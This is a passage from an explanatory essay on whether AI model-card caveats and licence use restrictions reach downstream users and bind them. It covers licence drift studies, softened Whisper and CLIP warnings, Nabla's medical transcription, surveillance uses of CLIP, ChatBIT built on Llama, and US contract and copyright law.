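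Recent research has improved the cards but hasn't settled whether people heed them. Yang and colleagues asked 23 practitioners to compare existing documentation for three models with a redesigned version. All 21 people who answered the questions about one of the models, the medical language model BioGPT, preferred the new version, both for understanding the model quickly and for consulting later. However, Yang and colleagues did not vary the order of the comparisons, and they asked only which version people preferred, without having anyone decide whether to use BioGPT in a clinic.

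*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes a more demanding test, in which participants received either a short card or a full report about an AI system and wrote an email advising for or against it. Those with the card took less time and wrote better emails, at every level of expertise. This is good evidence that presentation affects how well people use information when a task requires them to read it. It doesn't show whether they would have opened the card without being told to, or followed its advice when doing so would mean giving up a product.

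No published study appears to have directly tested whether developers read a model's caveats during ordinary work and act differently as a result. Chae and colleagues call for controlled experiments on downstream developers, which could fill this gap. Researchers could hire developers to build a small symptom checker and, without mentioning warnings, offer them a model and several alternatives on an imitation hosting page. Each developer would be randomly shown one of three cards for the same model. The first would have no caveats, the second would have only a vague one, and the third would rule out medical advice and report how often the model had missed heart attacks in testing.

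The page could record who opened the card and how long the caveat stayed on screen, and a quiz at the end could check who had understood it. The researchers would then examine whether developers had switched to another model, tested the model on chest pain, added a safeguard or told the client that the product was unsafe. They could also tell some developers about the heart-attack failures in person. If those developers acted on the information but developers with the detailed card did not, the likely problem would be that people overlook cards. If neither group acted, the problem would be that people ignore warnings they know about.

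Such an experiment would be expensive, which may help explain why nobody seems to have run it. If 20% of developers tested for chest pain without a caveat and 35% did so with one, researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hugging Face could reach many more people by changing the layout of real model pages, for example by moving the caveat next to the download button for a random half of visitors. Everyone could still find the caveat, so the experiment would not hide safety information. But Hugging Face would mostly see downloads and published modified models. It would usually not see a private product like the symptom checker, so it would still need to ask some developers what they had built.

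## Whether caveats survive reuse

The start-up may not get its model from the original developer. Hundreds of thousands of models on Hugging Face are modified versions of other models, and someone who downloads one sees the modifier's model card and licence. The original developer's caveats reach the start-up only if everyone in between has passed them on.

### The duty to pass terms on

Some licences, including Tencent's, require people who reuse the model to write the use restrictions into their own agreements. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, has the same rule and also requires them to give each recipient a copy of the licence. These conditions also cover modified versions, models trained to imitate the original, and hosted services, whose customers use the model over the internet without receiving its files. The *Gemma Terms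 of Use* sets similar conditions for Google's earlier Gemma models.

The CompVis licence prohibits several uses, including providing medical advice. If the start-up's model had come with this licence, a symptom checker would have broken its terms. A chatbot that only booked appointments would not have, but the start-up would still have had to include the ban on medical advice in its contract with the clinic. The clinic would then have known about the ban if it later considered asking the chatbot about symptoms.

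The duty covers the restrictions but not the model card. If the card reports how often the model missed heart attacks in testing, everyone down the chain can leave that figure out and still comply with the licence.

Most popular models have licences without use restrictions, so there is no duty to pass any on. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models had permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use. Another 17.8% had custom licences with use restrictions, and 3.4% were Gemma models. Google has since dropped the duty to pass on restrictions for its newest models. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced their release under Apache 2.0, with "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development".

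### Licences in applications

Licence drift is the loss or loosening of licence terms as people reuse a model. To measure it, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected records of about 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets from Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for Python files containing the full name of any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. The search found about 1.16 million files in 136,375 projects.

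A file can mention a model without using it, for example in a comment. Jewitt and colleagues therefore converted each file into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code and leaves out comments. They searched the trees for about 11,000 patterns that programs use to run models, and found 6,999 of the models in active use. They report the same number of projects before and after this check. A similar check in a later audit by some of the same researchers removed about 14% of projects, so the figure of 136,375 may be too high.

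Researchers used a program that recognises licence texts to identify each application's licences, then compared these with the licence of the model it used. In 128,568 of 362,424 application-model pairs (35.5%), the licences conflicted, nearly always because the model's was restrictive and the application's was permissive. Most of the conflicts involved licences written specifically for machine learning, which often restrict use. Only 0.4% of applications that used models with such licences kept a licence of the same kind, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licences, which require modified software to stay under the same terms, and 91.9% for permissive ones.

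About nine in ten application developers choose a permissive licence for their applications whatever the model's terms are, so they seem to pay little attention to the model's licence. This looks more like habit than a decision to discard restrictions.

However, 35.5% is probably an overestimate of how often developers break a duty to pass on licence terms. Code that loads a model by name usually doesn't include the model itself. When someone runs the application, their computer downloads the model from Hugging Face, which still displays the original licence. The application's MIT licence covers the developer's own code. Under the CompVis licence, the duty arises when someone shares the model or a modified version, so a developer who publishes only code may not have to pass on the terms.

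The duty would arise if the developer also ran the application as a public website. The restrictions would then naturally go in the website's terms of service, but Jewitt and colleagues checked only the files on GitHub. They also report, as a preliminary finding, that 81.5% of projects using proprietary models over the internet have permissive licences. An MIT licence on one of these projects doesn't cancel the model company's terms of service, and the same reasoning applies to many projects that use open-weight models.

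The result also depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's rules for comparing licences to the same stage of reuse, the rate fell to 3.2%. They reasonably object that these rules do not account for the special terms in AI licences. Their own rules require an application to include the model's original terms, even if the developer's code has a different licence.

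A developer can point later users to a model's terms without giving up a permissive licence. The release described in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of language models, contains only code and results. But its licence notes list the terms for each model studied, and include an instruction for anyone who distributes a modified version to check the terms that apply.

### Licences in modified models

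Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model has less excuse for dropping the original's terms, because they are sharing a modified version of it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared 320,065 pairs of models in which one was derived from the other. The licence had changed in 14.98% of pairs, about 48,000. Most people who modify a model therefore keep its licence label, whereas almost no application developers keep a machine-learning licence.

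When the label did change, it usually became less restrictive. People who replaced the Gemma licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts use. The study arranged 20 common licences in the order that best matched the direction of the changes, and 84% of changes followed that order. The Gemma licence and two Llama licences came first, followed by two versions of Open RAIL, and Apache 2.0 came much later. Some licences did not fit the pattern, such as the Llama 3.3 licence, which came after MIT.

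The overall rate does not show how often restrictions disappear, because it includes models that had none to begin with. Suppose a fifth of the original models had restrictive licences. If every licence change involved one of these models, about 75% of their modified versions would have lost the original licence, but if changes were equally common for all licences, only 15% would have.

A label can also be incomplete. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made some smaller models by training other companies' models to imitate its own. According to Chae and colleagues, each of these is covered by both the MIT licence and the licence of the other company's model. Someone who saw only "MIT" might not realise that other terms apply.

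Model cards also lose information. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that the card for a modified model was on average about half as long as the original's, and that about 30% of modified models had cards that described themselves as automatically generated. A shorter card need not omit the warnings, but some evidence suggests that many do. For *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), researchers collected 562 modified versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, and kept 388 whose cards contained certain keywords. Another small language model read those cards and judged that 331 described the modified model's task, but only 41 described any safety-related aims or measures. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the researchers were looking for models to test rather than surveying documentation, and they relied on a small model's judgements.

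### Missing licence texts

Even permissive licences contain a caveat, because their standard texts disclaim warranties and liability. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined whether developers include these texts. The researchers traced 124,278 chains, each leading from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of these, all three had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label. The researchers searched the files for a copyright notice and for the full licence text, accepting a match of at least 90%.

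Only 4.2% of the 4,077 models included the licence text, compared with 91.9% of the applications. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, only seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice. So in most cases, the disclaimer was missing from the original developer's files before anyone reused the model.

Leaving out the full licence text may matter little in practice. Hugging Face encourages developers to state the licence as a label on the model card, while GitHub users usually include a separate file. Anyone who sees "Apache 2.0" on a card can find the full text in seconds. A specific warning about chest pain would be much harder to recover after someone had deleted it.

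The researchers also examined 2,104 cases in which an application used one of the few models that had both items. The application preserved the model's copyright notice in only 121 cases (5.75%). This figure has the same weakness as the earlier one, because these licences require notices to accompany copies of the model, and many applications contain no copy. The audit left out behavioural-use licences, so it provides no direct evidence about use restrictions.

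### Licence terms and actual use

None of these studies examined whether people obeyed the restrictions, which would require finding out what the applications do. If a developer used a model with a restrictive licence to build an application that captions holiday photos, and released it under MIT, an auditor would record a conflict even if nobody had used the application for a forbidden purpose. A symptom checker released with a full copy of the CompVis licence would pass the audit while breaking that licence's ban on medical advice.

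Dropping a usage restriction when a model is republished can change who is to blame for misuse. Suppose somebody fine-tunes a model whose licence prohibits medical advice and republishes it under Apache 2.0. A start-up that downloads this version may have no reason to suspect a ban. It should still test its product, but the original developer can no longer argue that the start-up knowingly ignored a warning. The person who removed the restriction shares the blame. Whether the restriction still binds the start-up is a separate legal question.

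### Copying and softening warnings

Warnings in model cards usually reach later users only if someone chooses to repeat them. For example, OpenAI released the code for its image-matching model CLIP under the MIT licence but published no separate licence for the model itself, according to *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)*, a page that redistributes one version. People who reused CLIP therefore had no evident duty under a licence to repeat OpenAI's statement that all deployment was out of scope.

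The *Model Card for CLIP ViT-g/14* from LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data, repeats OpenAI's usage caveat almost word for word, including the ban on surveillance and facial recognition. It introduces the passage with "As per the OpenAI models" and adds a warning about LAION's own uncurated training data.

LAION's model card copied OpenAI's warning without weakening it, but the copied text attributes the need for testing to "our safety assessment", which referred to OpenAI's assessment of its own models. A researcher had trained LAION's model separately on different data, so it was not a modified copy of OpenAI's. The evaluation section of LAION's card covers accuracy and mentions no safety assessment. The advice to test before deployment is probably still good, but a reader could easily believe that LAION had done safety work that the card does not describe.

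Others who reused CLIP dropped the warning or published conflicting advice. Xenova converted OpenAI's model to run in web browsers and published a card, *clip-vit-large-patch14*, that links to the original and gives instructions for use but contains no warning. The chip company Qualcomm lists image search and content moderation as "Applicable Scenarios" on its *OpenAI-Clip* page, although OpenAI had advised against even experimental image search without thorough testing.

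A summary can weaken a warning without removing it. In its model card for *Whisper*, a speech-recognition model that hospitals have used to transcribe consultations, OpenAI writes, "We recommend against use in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". Microsoft writes on the *openai-whisper-large* page of its Azure catalogue that the model "should be used with caution in high-risk domains". A hospital that relied on Microsoft's page could use Whisper for high-risk work and have someone check the transcripts, whereas following OpenAI's advice would mean not using it for such work at all.

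Microsoft's page also omits OpenAI's warning that Whisper may invent words nobody spoke, though it does mention repeated text and uneven performance across languages. It reverses OpenAI's point about cost and surveillance. OpenAI worried that cheap transcription could help expand surveillance, but expected that cost was "not the limiting factor". Microsoft presents low cost as a benefit and suggests that cost "may limit the expansion of surveillance projects".

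Microsoft discloses that ChatGPT wrote the summary and tells readers to review the original card. This is better than presenting the summary as complete, but it leaves readers to find the errors themselves. Readers who think the summary is accurate might not open the original, and would then miss any warning the summary left out.

IT Brew (2024), a trade publication, also attributed the weaker wording to OpenAI. It reported that the company's guidelines advised using Whisper only "with caution in high-risk domains", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's card on Hugging Face. Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who used the stronger wording, referring to the card's "recommendations against use in high-risk domains".

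People can also restore a missing warning. Hugging Face staff originally wrote their own card for the large version of Whisper and linked to OpenAI's. ArthurZ, a staff member, later added OpenAI's section on appropriate uses in *Update README.md*, including the recommendation against use in high-risk domains, so readers no longer had to follow a link to find it. Pasting in the original warning is probably the safest approach for an unchanged copy of a model. After fine-tuning, the developer should also name who did the original testing and report any new tests, because the old results may no longer apply.

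## Models used in ways their cards advise against

Companies and researchers have used three well-known models in ways that the developers advised against or prohibited. A medical software company built a note-taking tool on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. A video-surveillance company built CLIP, OpenAI's image-matching model, into its products, although OpenAI had declared all deployment out of scope. Researchers linked to China's military adapted Llama despite Meta's ban on military use.

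Reported cases like these are a biased sample, so they can show how a caveat fails but not how often. When a developer reads a card and drops the project, there is no product for a journalist to find, so successful warnings go almost unnoticed. Much misuse of downloaded models also goes unnoticed. These three cases are public because the companies advertised their products and the Chinese researchers published a paper. Others, such as sexual deepfake models and the chatbots at the centre of lawsuits, tend to attract attention after someone has been visibly hurt.

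### Whisper in the consulting room

Hospitals have used a tool based on Whisper, although OpenAI advised against using the model in high-risk domains. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), published by the Associated Press in October 2024, reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool. Its maker, Nabla, had fine-tuned Whisper on medical language to transcribe and summarise appointments. Nabla estimated that the tool had already transcribed 7 million appointments.

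OpenAI's caveat does not name medical records, so it is debatable whether it covers this use. Its example of a high-risk domain is "decision-making contexts", and a note-taking tool makes no decisions. But OpenAI's stated concern was that "flaws in accuracy can lead to pronounced flaws in outcomes", which applies fairly well to medical records because a doctor may later choose a drug based on the note.

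The best evidence about the risk comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used nearly 40 hours of recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's hosted Whisper service in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the human transcript, then checked those clips by hand. This method misses invented text that was the same both times, so their figures are probably too low.

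The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Pauses may explain some of this difference, because people with aphasia pause more, and Whisper invented text more often in clips with long stretches of silence or background noise. Of the 312 faulty transcripts, 38% contained something the researchers classed as harmful, such as violence, a made-up health condition or a link to a website. One speaker described firefighters rescuing a father and a cat, and Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller".

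The clips averaged ten seconds, so a fifteen-minute appointment is as long as ninety of them. At an error rate of about 1% per clip, Whisper would invent something about once per appointment. This is only a rough estimate for the original model in 2023, since the recordings were interviews and not medical appointments. The researchers did not test Nabla's version, so the estimate may not apply to it.

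Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and found no comparable invented text. The comparison is biased against Whisper because they had selected the clips on which Whisper failed. Still, it suggests the fault was avoidable. The Associated Press report is not fully independent of the study, because Schellmann worked on both and the Pulitzer Center helped fund both. But Burke and Schellmann also interviewed engineers who had encountered the problem in their own work, including one who found invented text in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts.

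### Nabla's reply

Nabla (2024) replied in *How Nabla uses Whisper* that these faults in Whisper were "exactly why" it had spent three years and $5 million training its own version on 7,000 hours of recorded medical appointments. The company acted on the card's warning about limitations by changing the model, but it did not follow the recommendation to stay out of high-risk domains. This may be a sensible response, and a count of broken caveats would not record it.

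Nabla also described several safeguards. The transcript does not enter the patient's record. Software splits each draft note into separate facts, and a language model checks them against the transcript and the information Nabla already has about the patient. This should catch mistakes in the summary but is much less useful against mistakes in the transcript. If Whisper invents a penicillin allergy, the transcript will support the false statement in the note. The main protection is then the doctor, whom Nabla asks to review the note soon after the appointment.

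Nabla erased the audio, so doctors could not normally check a doubtful passage against the recording. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the Associated Press. Nabla answered that keeping every recording would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, and that doctors could keep one with the patient's consent and their employer's permission.

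Two days later, in *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine* (2024), Nabla reported that its model had invented nothing on the study's 187 clips. Human reviewers had checked the results three times. But the clips were an easy test by then. OpenAI's own service had failed on only 12 of them when Koenecke and colleagues retested them in December 2023. New recordings of medical appointments, with plenty of pauses, would have been more informative. *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), Health-ISAC's newsletter for the health sector, reasonably cautioned against assuming that Nabla's product shared all of Whisper's faults.

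Burke and Schellmann did not identify any patient harmed by a false transcript, but pointed out that such harm is hard to detect because appointments are confidential. Nabla said it had processed 9 million appointments and that users had never reported hallucination "as a significant issue", but users can report only the errors they notice, and patients bear any remaining risk. The company has since announced a $70 million funding round.

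OpenAI told Fox that it was working to reduce hallucinations. It also said that its policies prohibit customers of the hosted service from using Whisper for certain high-stakes decisions, while the card for the downloadable version recommends against high-risk uses. The restriction is therefore weaker for the downloadable version, which OpenAI has less control over.

Fox also reported a settlement between the Texas attorney general and Pieces Technologies, another company that sells AI for summarising medical records. The state had accused Pieces of endangering patients by overstating its product's accuracy. The case concerned what Pieces had told its customers, which a supplier's model card would not have changed.

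### Whisper since 2024

OpenAI's hosted service invented text in 83% of runs on the 187 clips in spring 2023 and in 6% in December, a drop far too large to be chance. Koenecke and colleagues credited an update OpenAI made in November. A warning is a weaker excuse for a fault that the developer can reduce. Customers of a hosted service receive such improvements automatically, while a company that runs downloaded model files has to install them itself.

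The downloadable model still invents text when no one is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that people download one version, large-v3, about 4.6 million times a month. In Zolkepli's tests, it produced words for 26 of 42 recordings of an empty room (61.9%) and for 97% of 600 music clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88% on clips without speech, while *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier, lower estimate of 40.3%. The figures depend on the recordings, the settings and whether a stray full stop counts as invented text. None of them is an error rate for medical appointments, which are mostly speech but include silences while a doctor types or examines someone.

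Outside researchers have shown that Whisper can be made to invent text much less often. Aparin and colleagues cut the rate to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. Zolkepli retrained the model on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts, and on computer-generated recordings of phrases Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", so that it would still transcribe them when somebody really said them. His best version produced words for only 2.4% of the empty-room recordings and recognised 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8% for the original.

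Zolkepli also tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added only the first kind of example, recordings without speech. It produced much less text than the original when no one was speaking, but it recognised only 41.1% of the spoken phrases and left out repeated speech entirely in 58% of clips. A medical note that omits a real allergy can be as dangerous as one that includes a false allergy. Nabla's result of no inventions in 187 clips would therefore be more informative with a count of what its model had missed.

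Several organisations train new speech models on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out obviously invented text. Zolkepli argues that the new models still learn to invent text during silence, because their training data has no examples of silence paired with an empty transcript. The cards for these models may not repeat OpenAI's advice.

### CLIP in security cameras

OpenAI's caveat for CLIP is much broader than its caveat for Whisper. It covers all deployment, as well as any use for surveillance or facial recognition. Download counts can't show whether anyone has disregarded it, but some companies have publicly described deploying CLIP.

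The clearest example is Network Optix, an American company whose software manages security cameras. According to Intel's *Rockets to Retail*, a 2025 promotional article, its platforms "integrate OpenAI's CLIP". Intel lists police departments, universities and shopping malls among the organisations that manage large numbers of cameras. It reports that Network Optix's customers use 4.5 million cameras, but doesn't specify how many of those send images to CLIP. Customers can search their recordings, or set alerts, for events such as car crashes or fights.

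A second company, Verkada, introduced a similar search in May 2024. Its *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search* explains that cameras detect people and vehicles and cut out pictures of them. CLIP converts each picture and each query, such as "person wearing a green hat", into a list of numbers, and the system finds the pictures whose numbers are closest to the query's. Verkada says that the search supports more than 31,000 organisations. The company uses "an open source version" of CLIP without naming its developer, so OpenAI's card may not apply. If the model came from LAION, its card would contain nearly the same ban on surveillance.

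Other companies make such uses easier. Ultralytics, which publishes computer vision tools, offers instructions for building an image-search website on OpenAI's CLIP "in just a few lines". A developer who starts from such a guide may never open the model card, though the guide does not prove that anyone has deployed the result.

Intel reports that Network Optix uses CLIP only to tell a person from a car or an animal, not to recognise faces. This complies with part of OpenAI's caveat, though nothing in the article suggests that the caveat was the reason. The rest of the caveat still applies, because searching security footage for people is surveillance on any ordinary reading, even if OpenAI's phrase "certain use cases" leaves a little room for argument.

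When OpenAI asked CLIP to sort photographs of faces into categories that included crimes and animals, it found significant disparities by race and gender. These changed with the choice of categories, which helps explain why OpenAI wanted even experimental image search tested with a fixed set of them. A drop-down menu comes close to meeting that condition, because a company can test each item on the list. But in 2025 Network Optix demonstrated a prototype that lets users type whatever they like, so nobody can test every query in advance. If a guard types "shoplifter", the system will look for the closest pictures, even though a picture can't show whether a person intends to pay.

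The companies' articles are advertisements, and neither mentions OpenAI's caveat or any test for racial disparities, though the companies may have done more testing than they describe. Neither article reports harm from a bad match, but that is weak evidence of safety, because a shopper whom a guard stops after an image search would probably never learn that CLIP had selected the picture.

OpenAI has a better defence for CLIP than for Whisper. It presented CLIP as a research model and published the test results that justified its warning, whereas the Associated Press reported that it had promoted Whisper as approaching human accuracy. But CLIP's card, which dates from January 2021, describes deployment as "currently" out of scope, which implies that OpenAI might change its mind. The word is still there more than five years later, and a developer who sees competitors using CLIP openly cannot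 tell whether OpenAI still means it.

### Llama in military research

Meta went further than OpenAI and prohibited this use in its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*. Users agree not to use the model for activities that risk death or injury, including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters article published on 1 November 2024, reported that six Chinese researchers had turned a Llama model into a military tool called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's army. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 military dialogues so that it could gather intelligence and answer questions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

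It is unclear which caveat applied to ChatBIT, because sources are inconsistent about which Llama model it was built on. Pomfret and Pang identify the model as Llama 2 but give the release date of the first Llama. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also calls it Llama 2 but cites the paper that introduced the first Llama, which Meta had released for research and non-commercial use. A later RSIS commentary, *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), names Llama 2. Cheung describes two other projects for which the model is clearer. Researchers at a state-owned aircraft manufacturer used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, and reported that it raised scores in a simulation by 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at an arms manufacturer's institute used it to control simulated troops.

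The military value of this work is doubtful. ChatBIT's developers reported that it beat Vicuna, another small model based on Llama, but some of the scores they used were designed for translations and summaries. In one comparison, it gave a better description of a US Army laboratory, which is useful for an analyst but far short of commanding troops. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called 100,000 dialogues "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data behind most language models. Meta had an obvious interest in playing down the project, though her point about the amount of data is fair. Pomfret and Pang could not establish whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

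Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", and that it took measures to prevent misuse. Neither the researchers nor China's defence ministry replied to Reuters, and the article reports no penalty for anyone. Cheung called the restrictions "paper tigers". They did not stop the project, but they let Meta say truthfully that it had not agreed to this use of its models. Such restrictions may therefore protect a company's reputation without protecting anyone else.

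Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was opening Llama to the American military. In Clegg (2024), *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, the company's head of global affairs wrote that US defence agencies and their contractors could use the models. One contractor, Scale AI, was already adapting Llama for tasks such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Meta had probably begun planning the change before Reuters reported on ChatBIT, because Fortune (2024) described many partners, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, and Meta is unlikely to have recruited them all in three days.

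Meta soon extended the permission to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In September 2025, Kaplan (2025) announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that Meta was adding France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and European Union institutions. Both announcements state that countries using AI for national security are responsible for doing so ethically and lawfully. Meta had also assigned responsibility to the user when it prohibited military use.

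Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* still prohibited military use in August 2026, and the Llama 4 policy, which Meta wrote after the first exceptions, also prohibits it. Meta tells government agencies and others whose plans the policy forbids that they can write to ask for permission, and that it will consider requests case by case. In practice, the rule now prohibits military use without Meta's permission, but someone who read only the policy would not know this. The exceptions suggest that Meta cares at least as much about who the user is as about whether language models are reliable enough for war, though such a reader might take the ban as a judgement that the models are too unreliable.

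Keeping Llama from China's army has also become less important, because Chinese companies now release strong models. Fortune (2026) reported that models from DeepSeek and Moonshot were getting close to the best American ones, and that Mark Zuckerberg had presented Meta's newest open models as a way to compete with them. The first of Meta's new models, Muse Glimmer, is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), so a Chinese army laboratory could build a new ChatBIT on it without breaking the licence.

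## Whether use restrictions bind anyone legally

Meta called the Chinese army's use of Llama unauthorized. Whether a developer could win a lawsuit over such use depends on the legal form of the restriction and on how the user obtained the model. Most of the detailed legal analysis concerns the United States.

### Requests, promises and conditions

Some restrictions are only requests. If a model card rules out medical advice and a start-up uses the model for it anyway, without having agreed to any terms, the developer has no claim for breach of contract.

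A restriction becomes a contractual promise when the user agrees to it. A user who breaks the promise may have to compensate the developer for its losses, and a court may order the user to stop. But the developer can enforce the promise only against the people who made it.

A licence condition is stronger than a contractual promise because it limits the copyright owner's permission. Someone who breaks the condition may be copying without permission, which is infringement. Copyright binds everyone, including people who never agreed to the licence, so the owner can pursue a stranger who obtained the work third-hand.

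A restriction does not become a condition of a licence just because the licence calls it one. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, explain that American courts allow a copyright claim only if the restriction is tied directly to the copyright permission. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), for example, a federal appeals court found that people who used bots to play World of Warcraft had broken a promise to the game's publisher but had not infringed its copyright, because the ban on bots did not concern copying. A ban on using a model for medical advice looks similar. Meta makes compliance with its use policy a condition of the Llama 3.2 licence, but a court could still treat much of that policy as promises rather than conditions.

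### Whether anyone owns the weights

Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, also think that developers probably own no copyright in a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Without a copyright, a licence condition would not work.

American copyright requires a human author, so the US Copyright Office will not register material that a machine produced without creative input from a person. It compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client who tells an artist what a picture should show and lets the artist decide how to make it. Henderson and Lemley argue that this reasoning applies at least as well to training, where developers choose the data and the method but an automatic process sets each of the model's weights.

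Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, however original they are. Weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output, so a court could find them purely functional even if it accepted the developer as their author.

Copyright protects ordinary software, even though programs usually reach users as ones and zeros that nobody wrote by hand. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because a compiler translates a program from code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. This distinction is reasonable, though a developer could answer that it shaped the model's behaviour through many deliberate choices about data and training. Chae and colleagues also think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, but they cite Henderson and Lemley for this and acknowledge that there is no settled precedent.

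A developer might instead claim copyright in the training data or in the software that runs the model. It could argue that the model contains the training data, but it usually doesn't own that data, and collecting whatever is available on the internet probably takes too little creativity for the collection to be protected. The argument would also be awkward for AI companies because, when authors and publishers sue them, they tend to deny that their models store copies of other people's work. The software is probably protected, but users can easily replace it with equivalent software.

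If Henderson and Lemley are right, people who download a model don't need the developer's permission under copyright law, so they lose nothing if the developer withdraws that permission. The same reasoning applies to permissive licences such as MIT, but it matters less because those licences forbid little.

### Whether the user agreed

Without a copyright, a developer has to rely on contract law and must first show that the user agreed to the terms. American courts usually enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but usually not terms that were only posted on a website. Many cases fall in between, such as when a sign-in page has a notice that anyone who signs in accepts the terms.

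People who download Llama from Meta's official repository have to click to accept its licence, but people who download a copy that another user re-uploaded may never have to agree to anything.

A use policy on a separate web page is particularly hard to enforce. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have been sceptical of terms that appear only behind a link, unless users knew or should have known about them. Either would be hard to show for Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, because the models' cards and licences do not mention it.

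The policy may also conflict with the licence. Most Qwen models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users broad rights without requiring them to accept anything and sets out all the conditions for passing the model on. Chae and colleagues conclude that this leaves no room for a use policy and that the licence will often override one. Other open-source licences have the same problem, because the Open Source Initiative does not approve licences that exclude particular fields of use. A start-up that took an Apache-licensed model could therefore probably build a symptom checker even if the developer had banned medical uses in a separate policy.

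Apache 2.0 does not expressly forbid use restrictions, so the developer could try to avoid this by making users click to accept the policy as a separate contract. But a user could reasonably argue that the developer had already given the permission it was now trying to take back.

### People who never made the promise

Even a clear contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If someone accepts a licence that bans medical advice and then republishes the model without the ban, the original developer may be able to sue that person. But a start-up that downloads the new version has no contract with the developer, so licence drift can end a restriction legally as well as in practice.

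Tencent tries to solve this problem by requiring each user to bind the next one to its terms, but later users are not bound once someone leaves the terms out. Courts have occasionally enforced terms attached to a particular object or piece of software against its later owners. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would help AI developers much, because courts dislike such restrictions and there may be no property for the terms to attach to.

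A developer that wins its case may still gain little. Courts normally award compensation for the developer's own losses, and a company that gave its model away loses little when a start-up uses it in medicine, even if a patient suffers heart damage as a result. A court order to stop using the model would be more useful, but the developer would first have to find out about the start-up's product.

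### When copyright law overrides a contract

Federal copyright law can defeat a contract claim even if the user clicked "I agree". State law governs contracts, and the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, since a company could otherwise use a contract to gain control that Congress decided to withhold.

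Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. But in 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius had accused Google of breaching its terms of service by copying the transcriptions, and the court decided that this was really a claim about copying. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial judge in California went further. X had sued a company for collecting and selling public posts from its social network. The judge held that X could not use terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people to create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress enacted.

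These decisions mainly threaten terms that forbid users to train competing models, because such terms restrict copying and protect the developer's market. A ban on medical advice instead restricts what people do with a model and is meant to protect patients. Henderson and Lemley think specific terms of this kind have the best chance of surviving, but expect strong challenges even to these if other courts adopt the reasoning in *X Corp.* The "mirage" in their title is a little stronger than their conclusion, since they accept that some terms may be enforceable against a user who actually agreed to them.

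They find that other laws offer developers little help. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but an open-weight model has no lock, and the Copyright Office does not think getting around a model's refusals counts as breaking one. The federal law against computer hacking covers entering off-limits parts of a system. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, it has not covered misusing something a person was allowed to access. A developer might also allege interference with its property, but in California this requires harm to the developer's own computers, and someone running a downloaded model doesn't use those computers.

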